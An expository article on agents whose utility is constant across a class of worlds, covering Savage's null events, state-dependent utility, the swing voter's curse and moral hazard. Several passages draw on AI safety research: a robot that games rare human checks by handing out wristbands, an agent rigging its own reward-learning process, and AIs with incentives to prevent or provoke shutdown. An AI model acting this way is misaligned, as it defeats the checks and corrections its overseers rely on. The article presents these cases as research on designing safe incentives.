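# Agents whose utility is constant across a class of possible worlds: choice, influence and evidence

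## What it means for utility to be constant across a class of worlds

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Most utility functions vary nearly everywhere, since almost any change makes an outcome a little better or worse for somebody. But some agents have a utility function that varies only within one class of possible worlds and has the same value in all the others, so nothing they do in those other worlds makes the outcome better or worse for them. Such an agent is most puzzling when it is nearly certain that it lives in one of the fixed-value worlds, because its actions then almost certainly make no difference to anything it wants.

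### Worlds, events and expected utility

Authors use the word "world" in different ways. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Savage (1972) called the object of a person's uncertainty "the world" and a full description of that object a "state". The object can be something small, such as a dozen eggs. If someone wonders which of them are rotten, there are 2¹² = 4,096 states, one for each possible set of rotten eggs. An event is a set of states, so "exactly one egg is rotten" is an event with 12 states. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. For example, breaking a sixth egg into a bowl of five good ones leads to a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and to no omelet if it is rotten.

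Savage's states are features of the world that the agent does not control. This works well in examples about eggs but badly in some others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a smoker who is deciding whether to quit. The natural states would be the different lengths of life she might have, but quitting changes how probable each of them is. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this difficulty by treating acts as propositions, on a par with propositions about the weather. Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds, so the proposition that the smoker quits is the set of worlds in which she quits. A world is one complete way things might be, including everything the agent does and everything that follows, and an event is a set of such worlds. Jeffrey's approach suits agents that may be able to influence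 which class of worlds obtains.

The numbers in a utility function get their meaning from choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. Both scales represent her preferences, because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary and her preferences fix everything else (utility is unique up to positive linear transformation). So if an agent's utility has the same value C throughout a class of worlds, the size of C means nothing by itself. We could shift the scale to make C zero without making those worlds worthless. The meaningful facts are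 that the value is the same across the class and how it compares with the values elsewhere.

To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each world by its probability given that action, and adds up the products. Conditioning on an event means discarding every world outside the event and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. For two events S and T the rule is

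P(S | T) = P(S and T) / P(T),

and the conditional expected utility E[u | T] is the average utility of the worlds in T, weighted by these rescaled probabilities.

### A contract that depends on a sealed coin

Suppose a firm holds a contract whose payment depends on a coin that somebody has already tossed and sealed in a box without looking. The contract pays the firm its profit if the coin landed heads, and a flat fee of 5 if it landed tails. The firm can take action A, which earns a profit of 10, or action B, which earns a profit of 8. Neither action affects the coin. The firm wants only the payment, so its utility in each world equals the payment it receives there.

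The heads-worlds are the worlds that count, and together they make up the event X. The tails-worlds make up not-X and are the constant worlds, with C = 5. The payment is the same in every tails-world, however else they differ. In some of them the firm took action A and its business did well, and in others it took B and its business did less well.

If the coin was fair, action A has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, and action B has ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5. The conditional value V(a) = E[u | X, a] is the expected utility of action a given that the actual world is one that counts, which here means that the coin landed heads. So V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 8. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a similar coin in work on the control of AI systems. It describes an agent whose reward is constant whenever the coin lands heads, so that only the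 tails-worlds count.

### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

The remark "the firm doesn't care about tails" could describe several situations. The contracts below all pay the firm its profit on heads and differ only in what they pay on tails.

| Contract | Heads, action A | Heads, action B | Tails, action A | Tails, action B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Fee set by a second coin | 10 | 8 | 0 or 10, equally likely | 0 or 10, equally likely |
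| Equal averages | 10 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

Under the flat fee, utility is the same in every tails-world: u(w) = C for every world w in not-X. This depends only on the utility function, not on probabilities, so nothing the firm learns can change it. Discovering a new action can't change it either, because that action also brings in 5 if the coin landed tails.

When a second coin sets the fee, utility is 0 in some tails-worlds and 10 in others. But its expectation on tails is 5 whichever action the firm takes, so E[u | not-X, a] is the same for every available a. This condition is weaker than requiring a flat fee, and it depends on what the firm can do. If the firm could bribe the person who tosses the second coin, it could raise the expected fee above 5, and the condition would fail.

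It can also depend on what the firm knows. Suppose the fee on tails is 10 when the firm's action matches the second coin (A with heads, B with tails) and 0 when it does not. Before the firm sees the second coin, each action has an expected fee of 5. After the firm sees it, the matching action brings 10 and the other brings nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition of an event that an agent cannot influence covers this kind of case. They represent an event by an indicator, which gives the probability that the event happened in each complete history. They call the event "unriggable" if the expected value of the indicator is the same under every policy the agent might follow, whatever the agent has observed so far, and "riggable" otherwise. The event "the firm's action matches the second coin" is riggable if the firm can look at the coin before it acts.

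The contract with equal averages illustrates a different idea, which Armstrong (2010) defines in *Utility indifference*. Utility is indifferent between two non-overlapping classes of worlds, S and T, when U(S) = U(T), where U(S) is the expected utility an agent would have if it were certain that the actual world was in S. Moving probability from S to T then leaves total expected utility unchanged, as long as their combined probability and the average utility within each class stay fixed. If the firm initially assigns actions A and B equal probability in both the heads-worlds and the tails-worlds, the heads-worlds average (10 + 8)/2 = 9 and the tails-worlds average (6 + 12)/2 = 9, so the firm's utility is indifferent between heads and tails.

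Utility in these tails-worlds still varies, and the variation affects what the firm should do. With a fair coin, action A is now worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 and action B is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 12 = 10, so B is the better action, whereas A was better under the flat fee. Indifference between two classes therefore does not make either class irrelevant to a choice. Nor does the irrelevance of a class to a choice imply indifference. Under the flat fee, the choice of action makes no difference on tails, but with the same initial probabilities the heads-worlds average 9 and the tails-worlds 5, so Armstrong's condition does not hold.

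### Three senses of "counterfactual world"

With a fair coin, the worlds where utility varies are as likely as those where it is constant. Cases are harder when the worlds where utility varies are almost certainly, or certainly, not actual. People often call such worlds "counterfactual", but the word has several meanings that require different calculations.

A world may be improbable but possible. Suppose the coin had only a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads and the box is still shut. The heads-worlds have a small positive probability, and V(a) is still an ordinary conditional expectation, with the same values of 10 and 8. The firm may open the box and find that one of these worlds is actual, so calling them "counterfactual" is imprecise.

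Evidence may already have ruled a world out. Suppose the firm opens the box and sees tails. Armstrong models learning this way, as a division of worlds into those that remain possible and those that have become impossible. If the firm's new probability of heads is exactly zero, conditioning on heads requires dividing by zero, so V(a) is undefined under the new probabilities. One can still calculate it from the probabilities the firm had before it opened the box, but then one has to explain why an agent should keep using probabilities it has since revised. Evidence in practice is rarely this conclusive. If the firm has only seen a photograph of the coin, the photograph might be fake, so the heads-worlds are improbable but still possible.

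Finally, a world may be counterfactual because somebody has stipulated it in a model. One starts with an accurate model of the firm, the contract and the coin, changes a single fact so that the coin shows heads, and calculates what would follow. The modeller may know that the real coin shows tails, and the altered world need not have any probability of being actual. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, bases a family of safety mechanisms for hypothetical future AI systems on this method. A machine learning system builds a world model that differs from the real world by design. The agent finds the action that maximises expected utility in the model, then performs it in the real world.

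The different senses can appear in a single paper. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink and later serves drinks at the bar. Their "policy counterfactual" method ties the robot's reward for serving a drink to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. The robot does not follow this policy, so this is a stipulated change to a model. Their "causal counterfactual" method ties the reward to cases in which a human checks the customer's ID. A human does check about one customer in a hundred, so the worlds on which the reward depends are improbable but possible.

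### Where the question arose

Outcomes that make no difference to any decision have been part of decision theory since Savage. He called an event null if, given that event, a person is indifferent between any two acts, and he took this to mean that the person considers the event virtually impossible. He noticed that this reading does not fit a person for whom every event is null, including the event that contains all states, since it makes little sense to say that the person thinks everything impossible. Savage instead interpreted this as a person who "simply doesn't care what happens to him". He set the case aside as uninteresting and excluded it with a later postulate. The firm with the flat-fee contract is a partial version of this case, since it has no stake in what it does if the coin lands tails but an ordinary stake if it lands heads.

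In a 2010 technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Armstrong proposed that designers could build indifference into an AI system. He imagined a person ready to blow up an AI if it turned against its makers, and designers who had altered the AI's utility function so that it would gain nothing by preventing the explosion. Armstrong intended the proposal for systems whose utility functions are too complicated for the designers to understand, so it adjusts the existing function rather than trying to write a better one.

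Both Savage's theory and Armstrong's proposal raise questions about how an agent like the firm behaves. Which action does it choose, and does the choice depend on the probability of heads? If it could tamper with the coin before the toss, when would it have a reason to? And if it receives strong evidence that the coin landed tails, does it keep pursuing the same aim?

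## Why constant utility and zero probability lead to the same choices

The firm with the flat-fee contract should take action A however unlikely heads is, as long as heads is possible. To see why, split the expected utility of an action a into the part that comes from the worlds that count and the part that comes from the constant worlds:

EU(a) = P(X | a) V(a) + (1 − P(X | a)) C.

Here P(X | a) is the probability of X if the agent takes action a. Collecting the terms in C gives

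EU(a) = C + P(X | a) (V(a) − C).

Now suppose that P(X | a) is the same positive number p for every action, as it is for a coin that somebody has already tossed. The difference between two actions a and b is then

EU(a) − EU(b) = p (V(a) − V(b)).

The constant C cancels out, and multiplying a difference by a positive number doesn't change its sign. So the action with the highest conditional value also has the highest expected utility, whatever p and C are. In the firm's contract, V(A) = 10, V(B) = 8 and C = 5, which gives the following values.

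| Probability of heads | EU(A) | EU(B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| One in a million | 5.000005 | 5.000003 | 0.000002 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The firm in the first row, which gives tails zero probability, makes the same choice as a firm that gives tails a probability of 999,999 in a million but has nothing at stake there. The firm has a reason to prefer A in every row except the last, where heads is impossible.

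With heads at one in a million, the advantage of A is 500,000 times smaller than with a fair coin. An agent that maximises expected utility still takes A, although a tiny extra cost of A in the tails-worlds would reverse its choice (and utility would then no longer be constant in those worlds). The size of the fee would affect the choice only if the firm could influence the coin. If the fee were 1,000, the firm would much prefer tails, but with a fair coin A would still be better, at 505 against 504.

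### What choices reveal about probabilities

Someone who watched the firm choose could not tell whether it thought tails was impossible or had nothing at stake if the coin landed tails. The usual way to find out how probable a person considers an event is to offer a prize that depends on it. Suppose an observer lets the firm choose between a bonus of 1 if the coin landed tails and a bonus of 1 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If the bonus is worth the same to the firm in every world, the firm picks the event it considers more probable. The observer can vary the share of red balls until the firm is indifferent, and that share is the firm's probability of tails.

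This method fails if the firm's utility is 5 in every tails-world, even with a bonus. A bonus on tails is then worth nothing to the firm, but a bonus from the urn is worth something if the coin landed heads. The firm therefore chooses the urn even when only one ball in a million is red, as would a firm convinced that the coin had landed heads. Tails is a null event for both firms, because neither prefers one act to another when the acts differ only on tails. Savage's theory, which derives probabilities from choices, assigns every null event probability zero. It therefore assigns tails probability zero for the firm with the flat fee, even if that firm knows the coin was fair.

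Null events are an extreme case of a wider problem. Expected utility is the sum of each state's probability multiplied by its utility, so if a state's probability doubles and every utility in that state halves, expected utility stays the same. The contract with equal averages shows how two quite different firms can make the same choices.

| | P(heads) | P(tails) | Utility on heads (A, B) | Utility on tails (A, B) | EU(A) | EU(B) |
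|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 8 | 6, 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Second firm | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.25, 5 | 15, 30 | 8 | 10 |

The first firm considers the coin fair and values money equally in every world. The second considers heads four times as probable as tails, but values a unit of money four times as much on tails as on heads. Both choose B. They would also agree about every other contract on this coin, because for each firm, probability multiplied by the value of a unit of money is the same on heads as on tails.

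Savage avoided this problem by assuming that a consequence is equally good in every state, which excludes the second firm. Choices alone don't show whether the assumption is true. If it is false, the person's utility is state-dependent, and we need other evidence to separate her probabilities from her utilities. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) proposed using the preferences she would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. Their axioms require her actual preferences to be consistent with these hypothetical ones.

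Asking both firms what they would do if the probability of heads were 0.8 would distinguish them. The first firm would switch to A, which would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, against 8.8 for B. The second firm already thinks that heads has this probability, so it would stay with B. But according to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical probabilities and so does not guarantee a unique answer. The same article develops a different set of axioms, originally from Karni and Schmeidler, that does guarantee one.

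Hypothetical questions of this kind don't help with the flat fee, because the firm already takes A and would still take it at any positive probability of heads we asked it to imagine. A theorem in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) has a corresponding restriction. It derives probabilities from a person's preferences between acts and her preferences between lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize. These probabilities are unique when conditioned on a set of states that excludes those with constant utility, because such states contribute the same amount to every act whatever their probability. An observer could therefore work out how probable the firm considers one heads-world compared with another, but not how probable it considers heads.

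### Effective disbelief

Designers of an AI system might want to use this equivalence to make the system act as if some event could never happen, without distorting its beliefs about the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this goal "effective disbelief" and show that designers can reach it by making the system's reward constant whenever the event happens.

Their proof compares two agents. The first disbelieves in not-X, so it conditions its probabilities over complete histories on X. If π is a policy, h is what the agent has observed so far and R is the reward, the agent maximises

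V(π, h) = E[R | X, π, h].

The second agent keeps the true probabilities, but its reward is R in X and a constant c in not-X. If p(h) is the probability of X given the observations h, the second agent maximises

(1 − p(h)) c + p(h) V(π, h).

If no policy can influence X, p(h) is the same for every policy. The second agent's value is then the first agent's value multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same policies are best for both.

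This extends the firm's calculation to whole policies and every point at which the agent might receive new observations. It assumes that the policy cannot change the probability of X. Otherwise, p(h) would differ between policies and the two agents could choose differently. It also assumes that the agent never learns for certain that not-X has happened. If it did, p(h) would be zero, so the first agent's expected reward would be undefined and the second agent would be indifferent between all policies.

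The condition must hold in the agent's own model of the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities, and they warn that designers must otherwise apply the method to the agent's estimates. An agent that wrongly thought it could influence a coin would not satisfy the condition.

The robot at the concert venue illustrates the method. Half of the customers are old enough to drink, and the robot can judge this correctly from their looks two-thirds of the time. It gains 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. It also loses 1 each time it asks for ID itself, and 1 each time a human check reveals that it got a wristband wrong. Since humans check only one customer in a hundred, the robot does best by giving everyone a wristband and selling them all drinks. This earns it 0.99 per customer on average, compared with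 about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

Now suppose that the designers set the whole reward to zero whenever no human checks the customer. Then only the 1% of worlds in which a human does check affect the robot's choices. In those worlds the human takes away any wristband that the customer should not have, so handing out extra wristbands sells no extra drinks. The robot loses an average of 1/3 per customer there if it goes by looks, since it is wrong a third of the time, and 1 if it asks for ID. Multiplying these losses by the 1% probability of a check gives 1/300 and 1/100, so going by looks still loses less. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks to exactly those customers whom it believes to be old enough. It treats every customer as if a human were going to check, even though it knows that the probability of a check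 is only 1%.

The example works only if the robot cannot affect whether a human checks and is never sure that nobody has checked. If it were sure, its reward would be constant and it would have no reason to withhold a drink from anyone.

### How such an agent differs from a deluded one

An agent that disbelieves in an event has false beliefs, whereas an agent with constant utility can know the truth. If the coin had a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads, a deluded firm would still expect heads, while the firm with the flat fee would expect tails. If someone opened the box and showed both firms a coin lying tails up, only the deluded firm would be surprised.

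They would make the same bets, though. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that someone who is sure a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds, and that an agent whose reward is constant on heads will do the same, because the bet can't change its reward if the coin lands heads. For the firm, heads and tails are reversed. Suppose that a guarantor covers all of the firm's losses on tails, so that it always ends up with exactly 5 there. Somebody offers the firm a bet that pays 1 on heads and costs 1,000 on tails. If the probability of heads is one in a million, accepting raises the firm's expected utility from 5.000005 to 5.000006, so it accepts, and the guarantor can expect to lose almost 1,000. A deluded firm would accept the same bet because it would be sure of winning.

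Constant utility does not change the beliefs of the firm with the flat fee, but it gives the firm no incentive to share them, so the firm's statements about the coin may be inaccurate. Making a statement is an action too, so if the contract still paid 5 on tails but paid an extra 1 on heads for having announced that heads was certain, the firm would announce it. The firm's reports can be accurate if its payment in the worlds that count does not depend on what it reports, or if somebody can read its probabilities directly, without relying on what it chooses to say.

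### Voters and the possibility of being decisive

Most people face a choice of this kind when they vote. A vote changes the result of a two-candidate election only if the other votes are tied or within one vote of a tie. In all the other worlds, her vote makes no difference to the result. If a voter cares only about who wins, her utility varies across those worlds, like the firm's when a second coin sets the fee, but its expected value is the same whichever way she votes, so the formula applies with C as that expected value. As long as her vote doesn't influence anyone else's, it also doesn't affect the probability that she is decisive. She should therefore vote as if she were certain to be decisive, whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten million.

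In the firm's contract, finding out that the coin landed heads would not change the profit from A or B. But if the other voters know something that a voter does not, she may learn a good deal about which candidate is better by finding out that their votes are tied.

*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1995) used this idea to explain why some people go to the polls but leave part of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. The time and expense of getting to the polls can't explain the gap, since the people who skipped the amendment were already there. Fatigue can't explain it either, because constitutional proposals come first on the ballot in Illinois.

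In their main example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. Everyone prefers the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think it is high with probability 0.9. The argument is easiest to follow with one informed voter, who votes for the better option, and two uninformed voters. A coin toss settles ties. The table gives the probability that the better option wins, depending on what the two uninformed voters do.

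| Other uninformed voter | She votes for the status quo | She votes for the alternative | She abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the status quo | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Votes for the alternative | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Abstains | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Suppose the other uninformed voter supports the status quo. If the cost is high, the informed voter does too, and the status quo wins with at least two of the three votes, however the remaining voter votes. If the cost is low, the other two votes are split and her vote decides the outcome. So her vote matters only when the alternative is better, and she should vote for the alternative even though she is 90% sure that the status quo is better. In the formula, p = 0.1 and C = 1, since the better option always wins when the cost is high. The conditional values are 0 for the status quo and 1 for the alternative, so their expected utilities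 are 1 + 0.1 × (0 − 1) = 0.9 and 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 1) = 1.

But the two uninformed voters can't both follow this advice. If one votes for the alternative, the other's vote matters only when the cost is high, so she should vote for the status quo. When neither can count on the other to do the opposite, they can both abstain and let the informed voter decide, so the better option always wins. If one of them voted instead, she could change the result only by creating a tie against the informed voter, which would help the worse option.

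Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove a general version of this in a model where voters are unsure how many others there are and some voters always support the same candidate. An uninformed voter who has no fixed allegiance and is indifferent between voting for the two candidates is strictly better off abstaining, even if voting costs nothing. The worse candidate is more likely than the better one to be one vote behind, because the informed voters without a fixed allegiance all support the better one. So an uninformed vote that affects the result is more likely to do harm than good. Fey and Kim (2000), in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*, reported an error in the published proof and supplied a correct proof.

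Feddersen and Pesendorfer took their idea from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Each company bidding for an oil lease has its own estimate of the lease's value. A bid matters only if it wins, and it tends to win when everyone else's estimate was lower. A company that bids its full estimate will therefore pay too much on average. Bidders, like voters, have to consider what would be true if their action mattered. Unlike voters, bidders also influence the probability that their action matters, because a higher bid is more likely to win.

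### Do people reason this way?

Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, tested whether people take into account what would be true if their vote mattered. Their working paper, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (2012), describes the experiment in detail. Each participant voted alongside two computers. A jar contained ten balls, and the participant knew how many were red and how many were blue. The software drew one ball at random and showed its colour to the computers but not the participant. All three then voted for a colour, and the participant earned $2 if the majority chose the colour of the ball.

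The participant also knew how the computers voted. If the ball was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with some probability q and red otherwise. Suppose that the jar contained seven red balls and q was 1/2. If the ball was red, the participant earned $2 whichever way she voted, because both computers voted red. Her vote decided the result only if the computers disagreed, which happened only if the ball was blue. So she should have voted blue, even though most of the balls were red. This raised her chance of winning from 77.5% to 92.5%. By the same reasoning, she should have voted blue however many red balls there were.

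Participants played 45 rounds, and the contents of the jar and the value of q varied between rounds. The colours swapped roles in some rounds, so nobody could succeed by always voting for the same one. The researchers chose these rules to keep the arithmetic trivial and make the other voters' behaviour clear. They counted participants as strategic if they settled on the right vote and kept to it. In a second version, a new group saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and later advised other people on how to vote without seeing those votes.

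| Version | Participants | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Computers' votes hidden, no feedback | 60 | 19% by round 40 |
| Computers' votes hidden, feedback after each round | 58 | 47% by round 40 |
| Computers' votes visible, no feedback | 58 | 78% after 45 rounds |
| The same group, advising on hidden votes | 58 | 21% |

Most people could work out that the ball was blue when they saw the computers disagree, but few could when they had to imagine the disagreement. Esponda and Vespa conclude that people struggle to draw inferences from hypothetical events, rather than from other people's actions in general. Low stakes don't explain the result, since the group that saw the computers' votes also learned that its own votes rarely mattered and still mostly voted correctly. The changing jars don't explain it either. In a further version, described in the online appendix to the published article, every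 round had seven red balls and q = 1/2, and even with feedback only 49% of the 59 participants were strategic by round 40.

Hints had little effect. The researchers asked participants whether their vote could change the majority's choice if the ball was red. Of the 76 who were not yet strategic, 62 correctly answered that it could not, but only 5 started voting strategically afterwards. Many participants therefore understood that their vote was irrelevant in some worlds but did not ignore those worlds when they voted. A full written explanation helped more, raising the share of strategic participants from 28% to 57% in the group without feedback. In another experiment, Aina, Amelio and Bruett similarly found that participants perceived hypothetical signals as less informative.

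Some other laboratory results look more favourable to the theory. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey varied how much voters knew, how many had fixed allegiances and how large the electorate was. Participants behaved much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts, as if they were aware of the swing voter's curse. Esponda and Vespa reply that such experiments test at once whether people condition on being decisive and whether they have correct beliefs about how others will vote. Uninformed participants may also abstain because they follow a norm of leaving decisions to people who know more, without having worked out when their own vote would matter.

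## When the agent can influence which worlds obtain

Suppose that nobody has tossed the firm's coin yet and that the firm can tamper with it. P(X | a) then varies between actions, so it no longer drops out when the firm compares them. The expected utility of an action is still C + P(X | a)(V(a) − C), so the firm does best by choosing the action that maximises

P(X | a) (V(a) − C).

The firm gains by making heads more likely if V(a) − C is positive, meaning it can earn more on heads than the fee, and by making heads less likely if V(a) − C is negative.

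For example, suppose heads has a one-in-a-million chance and would bring the firm a profit of 10. The firm can double this chance by tampering, but the expense reduces its profit on heads to 9. The last two columns show P(X | a)(V(a) − C) in millionths.

| Action | Chance of heads | Profit on heads | Fee of 5 | Fee of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the coin alone | 1 in a million | 10 | 5 | −2 |
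| Tamper with it | 2 in a million | 9 | 8 | −6 |

The firm tampers if the fee is 5 but leaves the coin alone if the fee is 12. With the higher fee, it would do better still by making heads impossible, which would raise the product to zero. So whether the firm tampers now depends on the size of the fee, which did not affect the choice between actions A and B. The firm also no longer behaves as if it were convinced the coin will land heads, because a firm with that conviction would see no point in tampering and would keep its profit of 10.

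Suppose that an AI system's utility is C whenever somebody presses its shutdown button. If it can do better than C by continuing to run, it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it can only do worse, it has a reason to get somebody to press it. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced a report on utility functions meant to make an AI shut down safely without creating either incentive. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead recommends building systems whose goal is to be shut down. Such a system would press its own off-button if it had access to it. Without access, it might manipulate people into shutting it down, although the article argues that this problem is not so serious.

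### Why a low probability is no deterrent

The firm gives up a tenth of its profit to gain one more chance in a million because it compares products, so the ratio between the probabilities matters. An action that doubles the chance of heads is worth taking as long as it leaves more than half of V(a) − C. With a fee of 5 and a profit of 10, the firm would accept any profit above 7.5 in return for doubling the chance, whether from one in a million to two in a million or from 1/4 to 1/2.

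A low starting probability also allows larger ratios. If the firm could turn its one-in-a-million coin into a fair one, it would multiply the chance of heads by 500,000. It would do this for any profit above 5.00001.

An ordinary firm would also consider what tampering costs when the coin lands tails. If tampering cost it 1 either way, its payment would fall to 9 on heads and 4 on tails, lowering its expected payment from 5.000005 to 4.00001. The firm with the flat fee receives 5 on tails whatever it spends, so it ignores the cost on tails. It would ruin its business in all the tails-worlds for a slightly better chance of heads, provided that its profit on heads did not fall too far.

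With a fee of 5, tampering leaves the firm with 9 instead of 10 on heads and with 5 either way on tails. Comparing the actions one result at a time therefore favours not tampering, but this comparison is only valid if tampering doesn't affect how likely each result is. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent that learns what its goal is while pursuing it may steer the learning towards an easier goal, even if this is certain to reduce its reward by the standard of every goal it is considering.

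### Arranging for heads to come at the right time

The firm can also gain by influencing which worlds are heads-worlds, without making heads more likely overall. Suppose its profit is 0 or 20 with equal chance and the fee is 5. If a fair coin lands independently of the profit, the firm's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. If the firm ensures heads, its expected utility is 10. But if it can see its profit before it sets the coin, it can choose heads when the profit is 20 and tails when the profit is 0, for an expected utility of ½ × 20 + ½ × 5 = 12.5.

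The chance of heads is still 1/2, as with the independent coin, but V(a) has risen from 10 to 20. The fee now works as insurance, because the firm collects its profit in good times and the fee in bad ones.

Sorting worlds in this way requires information. Suppose the firm has only a forecast of its profit, which is right with probability q whether the profit will be high or low. If it chooses heads exactly when the forecast is high, its expected utility is 2.5 + 10q. This is more than the 10 it would get from guaranteed heads only if q is above 3/4. So the firm has a reason to look for a forecast more accurate than that, and to put off setting the coin until it has one.

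### Riggable events and the wristband robot

Sorting helps explain why Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable only if no policy can change its probability, whatever the agent has already observed. A firm that sets the coin after seeing its profit may leave the overall chance of heads at 1/2. But once it has seen a profit of 20, some policies make the chance of heads 1 and others make it 0, so heads is riggable.

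The robot at the concert venue can rig the event "this customer has a wristband" by handing out wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate that its two rewards work well separately but badly together.

If the robot's only aim is to avoid penalties, it gives wristbands to the customers who look old enough and to no others. For a customer who looks old enough, giving a wristband is wrong with probability 1/3 and a human notices with probability 1/100, so the expected penalty is 1/300. Withholding the wristband has an expected penalty of 2/300. These figures are reversed for a customer who looks too young. Asking for ID lowers the robot's utility by 1, so it never asks. If its only aim is the reward for drinks, it serves exactly those customers who have wristbands.

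When the robot adds the two rewards, it considers how its decision at the door affects its later sales at the bar.

| Policy at the door | Expected penalty | Chance of a wristband at the bar | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by looks | 1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 |
| Give everyone a wristband | 1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 |

A customer with a wristband is worth 1 at the bar, and one without is worth 0 because the robot does best to refuse service. Giving everyone a wristband nearly doubles the chance of a sale and adds only 1/600 to the expected penalty. Checking more customers would help surprisingly little. If humans checked a fraction c of the customers, the robot would get 1 − 4c/3 on average from giving a wristband to someone who looked too young, and 0 from withholding it. Humans would have to check more than three-quarters of the customers before the robot preferred to withhold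 it.

### When the agent can't change the probability but can still influence the event

An event can be unriggable even though the agent influences it. Suppose the firm cannot see its profit in advance but can install a device that turns the coin to heads if the profit is high and to tails if the profit is low. After deciding whether to install it, the firm can do nothing more. The chance of heads is 1/2 with or without the device, so heads is unriggable, but the device raises the firm's expected utility from 7.5 to 12.5. A firm that disbelieved in tails would also install the device, expecting it to guarantee a profit of 20.

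Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example in chess. If a coin lands heads, an agent plays white and receives a reward if white wins. If the coin lands tails, it plays black and receives a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without changing which side it will play. Each reward still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the agent prefers to swap them, because it can then earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

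They therefore introduce a stricter condition, calling a process for learning a goal "uninfluenceable" if the goal depends only on the agent's environment and the agent's actions merely reveal it. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother would certainly recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can rig the process by asking the mother. If the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely, each parent recommends banking with probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the career. If the parents always agree, the child can only discover the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable.

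Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, an unriggable process is equivalent, in expectation, to an uninfluenceable one. The chess example shows why designers can't rely on this equivalence when the set is smaller.

### Moral hazard

Economists have long studied people who can influence the events they bet on. An insurer that pays too much for a house fire may encourage customers to be careless or even to burn down their houses. Economists call this moral hazard. Savage's theory is usually thought not to apply to such cases, and the economist Jacques Drèze began developing an alternative in 1961 and extended it in 1987.

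Baccelli's *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019) illustrates the problem using the example of a manager who bets on promotions. She controls her own employee's promotion, since she can give it any probability from 0 to 1. By recommending or criticising a colleague's employee, she might be able to move the probability of that employee's promotion between 1/4 and 3/4, which gives her influence but not control. An observer sees her bets but not how she affects the promotions.

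In the simplest version of the theory, each thing she might do corresponds to a probability distribution π over the possible states, and Π is the set of all these distributions. She does whatever is best given the bet she holds, so a bet f has the value

v(f) = max E_π[u(f)], with the maximum taken over all π in Π.

An observer could tell that she has this influence from when she prefers to learn the result of a coin toss. Suppose the toss determines whether she will receive $100 for promoting her employee or $100 for not promoting him. She can make sure of the money if she sees the toss before she decides, but she has only an even chance if she has to decide first. Somebody without influence would not mind when the toss took place. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, explains that Drèze gave up the usual axiom that the timing makes no difference. Drèze interpreted a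 strict preference for learning the result early as a sign that the person believes she can influence the state.

Influence can also make an event look null when the person considers it possible. If the manager will receive $100 for not promoting her employee, she doesn't care whether she would have received $50 or nothing for promoting him. Similarly, a firm that had a fee of 12 and could prevent heads would not care whether its profit on heads was 8 or 10.

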